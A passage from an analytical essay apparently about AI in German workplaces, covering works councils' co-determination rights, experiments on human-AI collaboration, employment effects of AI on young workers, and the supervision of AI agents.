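A better test would use the 160 firms that took part in both surveys to see whether acceptance rose more in those that began to involve their works council than in those that did not. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack used these firms to check general trends but did not report that comparison. An experiment would be stronger still. A company could involve staff early in some randomly chosen departments, then ask employees in all departments what they thought.

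### What works councils can manage alone

Many works councils struggle to use their rights under the Works Constitution Act. In the first survey, half of the works councils in the cooperative group had enough time to learn about AI, compared with only 21 per cent in the other group. By 2025 management was informing works councils better and more training was available, but the share with enough outside advice had fallen from 47 to 33 per cent. Only 17 per cent had used their right to an expert.

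Disputes about what counts as AI also became more common, rising from 22 to 28 per cent. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suggest a possible reason is that the employer may have to pay for an expert if a program counts as AI. Works agreements have nevertheless spread, and the number of firms with one specifically on AI rose from 4 to 31. Among the firms in both surveys it rose from 2 to 12, so the increase is not just due to the new sample.

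Unions doubt that this is enough. In *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*, Klengel (2026) grants that works councils do their best to limit the risks of AI, but considers standards that reach beyond individual companies indispensable in the medium term. He heads the labour law institute of the Hans Böckler Foundation, which belongs to the German Trade Union Confederation. The survey results support his view, since a right that depends on time and expertise protects employees unevenly. The union ver.di was already calling for wider co-determination on personality rights and for advice on AI for employee representatives in 2018 and 2019, according to slides published by the association Gelbe Hand.

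In the meantime, works councils can start from Gemeinsame Arbeitsstelle RUB/IGM's *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI*, a model works agreement from a joint office of Ruhr University Bochum and the union IG Metall. It has clauses on substitution, training, pay and performance monitoring, but each works council still has to persuade its own employer. DGB Baden-Württemberg's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Arbeitswelt* describes a public-sector agreement won by the staff council of the city of Stuttgart. The administration must assess AI before using it, including whether co-determination can still steer it at all.

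For an institute that advises companies, the ten theses that Fraunhofer IAO published with ver.di are a clear commitment to involving employees. They add no evidence on whether involvement produces acceptance.

According to Bitkom's guide, employers in negotiations aim to keep dealings with the works council as simple and unbureaucratic as possible so that they can introduce new systems faster. A separate framework agreement on AI is one option, but the guide stresses that a works council cannot force an employer to sign one. A company can also add AI to its existing IT agreement or discuss each system as it comes up.

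Where talks are difficult, Bitkom suggests a temporary agreement under which the works council tolerates a system while both sides monitor it and the works council can audit it. This resembles the pilots that Stowasser and Suchy recommend, and it may suit Bauer, who likes to experiment first and settle the rules later. The works council takes a risk, because a system in daily use is hard to remove. Both sides would be wise to agree beforehand on an end date and on the conditions under which the company would switch the system off.

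## Experiments and job data: does AI support or replace?

Bauer assumes that people do better work with AI support, and he expects work will not run out. The experiments and employment figures relevant to these claims come from other researchers, none of whom set out to test his views.

### Better than the person, or better than the AI?

The best-known experiment on AI in knowledge work is already dated, because it used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published that year, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work with or without the model. One group had 18 short tasks typical of consulting, such as proposing and marketing a new product. In that group, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12 per cent more tasks than those without it, worked 25 per cent faster and produced results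 that graders rated about 40 per cent higher.

The other group had to advise a company on its brands, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The researchers chose this task because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. About 84 per cent of the consultants without AI found the right answer, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those with it.

Katharina Hölzle, who now heads Bauer's institute, used the experiment in a talk at the Federal Chancellery. Her slides in *KI trifft Realität* (Hölzle, 2024) include the finding that weaker consultants gained the most but leave out the task on which AI did harm. The two results should be presented together, because someone who needs a lot of help will probably also struggle to notice when it is wrong.

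These comparisons show that AI helps the person, but testing whether the person helps the AI requires a comparison with the AI working alone. Ethan Goh and colleagues made both comparisons in a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and physicians without it 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it did not use it to full advantage.

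*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, covers 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did clearly better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The loss came mainly from decision-making tasks. When the person was better than the AI, the two together usually outperformed either alone, but when the AI was better, adding the person usually made the result worse.

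The clerk at the invented insurer improves on the assistant's decisions only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. Suppose the assistant decides 90 of 100 difficult claims correctly and she reviews them all. If she catches five of the ten errors but wrongly overrules nine good decisions, the pair gets 86 right. That may be far more than she would manage alone, but it is less than the assistant's 90. If the insurer then buys a system that gets 98 right, she has only two errors left to find, and two mistaken corrections would cancel out everything she could add.

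In the meta-analysis, people and AI together did not perform significantly better or worse when the AI explained its output. This result is also awkward for Bauer, who expects explanations to help users correct a system. Explanations may still matter for his other reason, that people should be able to contest a decision.

Vaccaro and colleagues' average is limited evidence against Bauer for two reasons. Only about a tenth of their comparisons involved creating something, such as a text, and in those the pairs did better than in decisions. Also, hardly any of the experiments divided a job so that the person and the AI each took the parts they did best, as Bauer's colleagues recommend. In most of them, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision. In the clerk's case, a sensible division would have her ring the plumber and inspect the damage, since the assistant can do neither,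 so she would add information instead of second-guessing a result.

### What newer experiments add

In 2025 Dell'Acqua and another group of colleagues published *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a study in which 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. One person with AI produced work about as good as two people without it. For the worker this is augmentation, but the employer could equally conclude that it needs one person instead of two.

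Experienced specialists do not always work faster with AI. The research organisation METR had 16 software developers work through 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. With the tools of early 2025, they took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. When METR repeated the trial with newer tools, its estimates suggested a gain, but it considered the data unreliable because many developers held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. That reluctance is a sign that the tools had become more useful.

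The models in all these trials are older than the ones companies can buy now, and AI working alone has since improved. In OpenAI's GDPval test, experts compare work samples from 44 occupations without knowing their source. In December 2025 they rated GPT-5.2's work as at least equal to a professional's in about 71 per cent of comparisons. If Vaccaro and colleagues' pattern holds, each such improvement shrinks the set of decisions in which a human reviewer raises the average quality. It does not affect the other reasons for keeping a person in the task, such as responsibility, the law and the chance to learn.

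The developers misjudged their own speed, which is also a reason to be cautious about employer surveys. ifaa's *Neue AI@Work Umfrageergebnisse zeigen*, published in November 2026, reports on an online survey of companies across the European Union that use AI, with more than 2,600 participants. ifaa, Sascha Stowasser's institute for applied work science, designed the survey for a European employers' institute. About 43 per cent reported less pressure on employees, 37 per cent said staff could concentrate more on valuable work, and 33 per cent reported higher productivity.

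ifaa speaks of a possible "win-win" situation. But it asked about the one AI application that had benefited each company most, and it asked the company rather than the staff. Even for these best cases, fewer than half reported less pressure. The survey shows that the kind of support Bauer hopes for exists in some firms, but it cannot show how often AI has the opposite effect.

### German employment since ChatGPT

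The most informative German figures on jobs come from the Federal Employment Agency's Institute for Employment Research (IAB). In *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger?*, Arntz, Dinelli and Schlenker (2026) found no general fall in employment due to AI. They compared occupations by exposure, meaning how far AI could affect their tasks, and followed full-time employment from 2022.

Age makes a large difference. According to IAB's *KI bisher kein Jobkiller, aber Berufseinsteiger zunehmend betroffen* (2026), a press release on the study, employment of people aged 30 to 39 grew by almost 6 percentage points more in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones. For those aged 40 to 64, growth was about 5 points higher. For those aged 20 to 29, it was 1.2 points lower, a gap that is small enough to be chance but has been widening.

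Schlenker thinks the weak economy hurt young workers much more than AI did. Their employment in occupations concentrated in struggling industries fell by 4.2 per cent between 2022 and 2025. The clearest warning signs of harm from AI were in manufacturing and in occupations that do not usually require a degree. This is awkward for Bauer, who bases his view that people move up to planning and supervision on factory work.

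The ifo Institute in Munich sounded more alarmed a month later in *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* (2026), which tracks employment and hiring in 140 occupations. Knauth (2026) reports in *Ersetzbar am Arbeitsplatz* that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed occupations fell by 14 per cent after 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Data entry and word processing are the most exposed, followed by software development and accounting.

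The two institutes disagree less than their figures suggest. ifo studied a younger group than IAB, and its 14 per cent is the total fall in that group's employment. IAB's 1.2 points is the difference between occupations more and less exposed to AI. A fall in employment can have many causes, including the economy, smaller age groups and longer studies. Comparing occupations removes the causes that affect both groups of occupations equally.

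The ifo Institute found that employment across all ages had risen by 1.8 per cent in occupations exposed to AI and dropped by 6.4 per cent in the others. It would be wrong to credit AI with this difference, because the occupations that AI hardly affects are mainly manual, and a weak economy can hurt those regardless of AI.

Vacancies respond faster than employment because a company can stop hiring long before it dismisses anyone. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), from the Halle economic research institute IWH, reports that advertised jobs fell more sharply in knowledge, technical and creative occupations than elsewhere. The number of software developers looking for work also rose, especially among the highly qualified. The institute says its data cannot separate the effects of AI from those of the weak economy or other structural change.

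This evidence comes from an early stage of adoption. According to a survey brief by IAB (2026), just under 25 per cent of German establishments used generative AI in 2025, up from 5 per cent in 2023. Since about three quarters were still not using it, stable employment is weak evidence of what will happen once they do.

The ifo Institute's *A Quarter of Companies in Germany Expect Job Cuts* (2025) reports that 27.1 per cent of companies expected AI to reduce jobs within five years, while 5.2 per cent expected it to add some. Companies affected by cuts would lose about 8 per cent of their jobs on average, or roughly 2 per cent of all jobs if those companies were of average size. A loss on that scale would be hard on the people concerned, but it would not mean that work was running out.

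Zika, Hassemer and colleagues (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, modelled the potential effects of AI instead of asking companies. Such a projection depends on assumptions about how quickly firms adopt AI and where they spend the gains, so it can show that Bauer's expectation is consistent but cannot confirm it.

### Young workers elsewhere

The American evidence points more strongly to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses payroll records covering millions of workers. By mid-2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

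The researchers compared young workers within the same firms, so a bad year for a whole company cannot explain the gap. But something that hit particular occupations at the same time, such as higher interest rates or the end of the software hiring boom, still could. The decline appeared in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, and not where they mainly use it for support. This is the best evidence so far that Bauer's distinction matters for jobs. However, the researchers measured automation and support by occupation, so the difference may reflect the nature of the work more than employers' choices.

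Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard came closer to observing actual use. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations about chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and working hours. They found effects close to zero on both up to 2024, even for workers whose employers encouraged the tools. This was not an experiment either, because people and firms chose whether to use chatbots. The study is also better evidence about people who already had jobs than about those who were not hired.

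So far, total employment supports Bauer's view, but the situation of beginners does not. Bauer expects people to move up from lower-level activities, and graduates who never get a first job have none to move up from.

### Supervising agents

An assistant that drafts replies keeps the clerk involved in every claim. An AI agent could take a claim from receipt to payment and call her only when something went wrong. According to idw's *KI-Agenten in Unternehmen* (2026), a press release on a white paper from Plattform Lernende Systeme, employees would then set goals and limits, oversee networks of agents, and step in when the system is uncertain, when goals conflict or when safety is at stake.

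Employees thus become coordinators and controllers who spend less time creating and more time checking. Rahild Neuburger, a member of the working group Bauer used to co-head, says that subject knowledge remains indispensable and that people also need to learn how to delegate. But the press release cites a study in which 95 per cent of firms could not show a measurable return on such projects, and it warns that an agent's errors can grow from one step to the next.

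Two of Bauer's colleagues have rebuilt a basic concept of their discipline to make room for agents. In ergonomics, a work system consists of people who turn an input into an output, using technology within an organisation and an environment. Everything except the people counts as passive. Hölzle and Haner (2025), in *Human-Centered AI-Paired Work Systems*, argue that this no longer fits, and point out that it never fitted a shepherd with a dog. They place AI in the system in several ways:

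- **As a tool.** AI belongs to the technology, like any other program, and the person carries out the task.
- **As an actor.** AI works beside the person, and the split between them can change at every stage. A person might notice the problem, for example, and the AI analyse the data.
- **As a supervised team.** People lead "AI employees" that do the work.
- **As a controller.** The AI supervises the people.

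Hölzle and Haner's smallest unit is one person with two AI systems, a personal agent that helps with planning and learning and another that works on the task. The two agents need rules for working together, or the person will have to resolve their conflicting advice. Hölzle and Haner also want companies to match people with suitable systems. They cite an experiment in which conscientious people did better work with an AI prompted to be open to new ideas, while extroverts did worse with a conscientious one.

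The model describes possible arrangements, but Hölzle and Haner do not test which works best. They are more open than Bauer about substitution. They expect agents to carry out entire tasks soon, "thereby replacing human work", and note that the result would be a purely technical system. Someone would then have to decide to keep a person in it.

### Promotion or leftovers

On paper, agents fulfil Bauer's forecast that people would organise, control and monitor processes. Whether this is higher-level work depends on what the supervisor is allowed to decide. A clerk with the title of AI coordinator has a bigger job than before if she sets the rules for payments, samples the agents' decisions and reopens cases. If she only confirms what appears in a queue, she has the process-tending job from the 2021 table.

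Even the better version may weaken the skill it depends on. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, their detection rate was 22 per cent, down from 28 per cent before AI was introduced. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed, and colonoscopy is not office work. But a clerk who no longer decides claims could lose her judgement in the same way, and she would need it most when the agents failed.

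Beginners also lose the simple cases on which today's supervisors learned the trade, because agents now handle them. If firms also hire fewer young people, as the American data and perhaps the German data suggest, they will save money for some years but then have nobody who has learned to check the work. Under the 2020 criteria, the insurer would keep some simple claims for beginners. But a single firm has little reason to do this if it can hire experienced clerks from its competitors.

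The number of jobs matters as well as their quality. If one clerk with AI agents can do the work of five, her own job may be excellent, but the other four people still need something to do. In a briefing on deskilling for the Austrian parliament, the technology assessment institute of the Austrian Academy of Sciences (ÖAW-ITA, 2026) considers the effects on employment unclear. It reports wide agreement that training has to be accompanied by distributional and social policy, while Bauer's interviews concentrate on training.

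### The reply open to Bauer, and what would refute it

Bauer could answer that none of this contradicts him, because he said good outcomes depend on work design and new products. The Danish results and the difference between automation and support in the American data are consistent with that answer. Vaccaro and colleagues' findings are too, since few of the experiments they covered tried a well-planned division of labour.

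Researchers from Fraunhofer and the Vienna Chamber of Labour take the same view in a recent study. News.at's *Dystopie oder Fortschritt* (2026) reports that they spent two years working with works councils and trade unionists on four scenarios for work in 2040. The scenarios range from shared progress to a "fatal dystopia" of surveillance in which employees have no say. The chamber does not present them as forecasts, and they cannot prove that the choice between these futures is open.

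One of them, "Brave New World", should worry Bauer in particular. In it, AI systems become more transparent and better regulated, and people come to trust their decisions and give up their say in the process. Transparency leads people to stop objecting, whereas Bauer hopes for the opposite.

The weakness of his reply is that it fits every outcome. If jobs disappear, the companies designed the work badly, and if jobs grow, they designed it well. To become testable, the claim has to predict a difference between companies that use similar AI in different ways. Three findings would count against it:

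1. Firms that give employees real control over AI, train them and keep instructive tasks for them cut as many jobs as similar firms that do not, or their employees lose just as much skill.
2. Firms that use the time saved for new products and services create few additional jobs, or fill them with new hires while the people who lost their tasks leave.
3. Agents working alone do better than agents with trained supervisors, even where the supervisors have time, authority and a sensible share of the work. Firms that kept people in such tasks would then pay for it in quality as well as wages, and competition would push them towards substitution whatever their managers preferred.

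The German data compare occupations, not employers, so they cannot yet settle the first two. Researchers could link IAB's surveys of AI use in establishments to employment records and follow the same firms for several years, including a period of economic recovery. If young people's employment in exposed occupations kept falling during the recovery, the weak economy could no longer be the main explanation.
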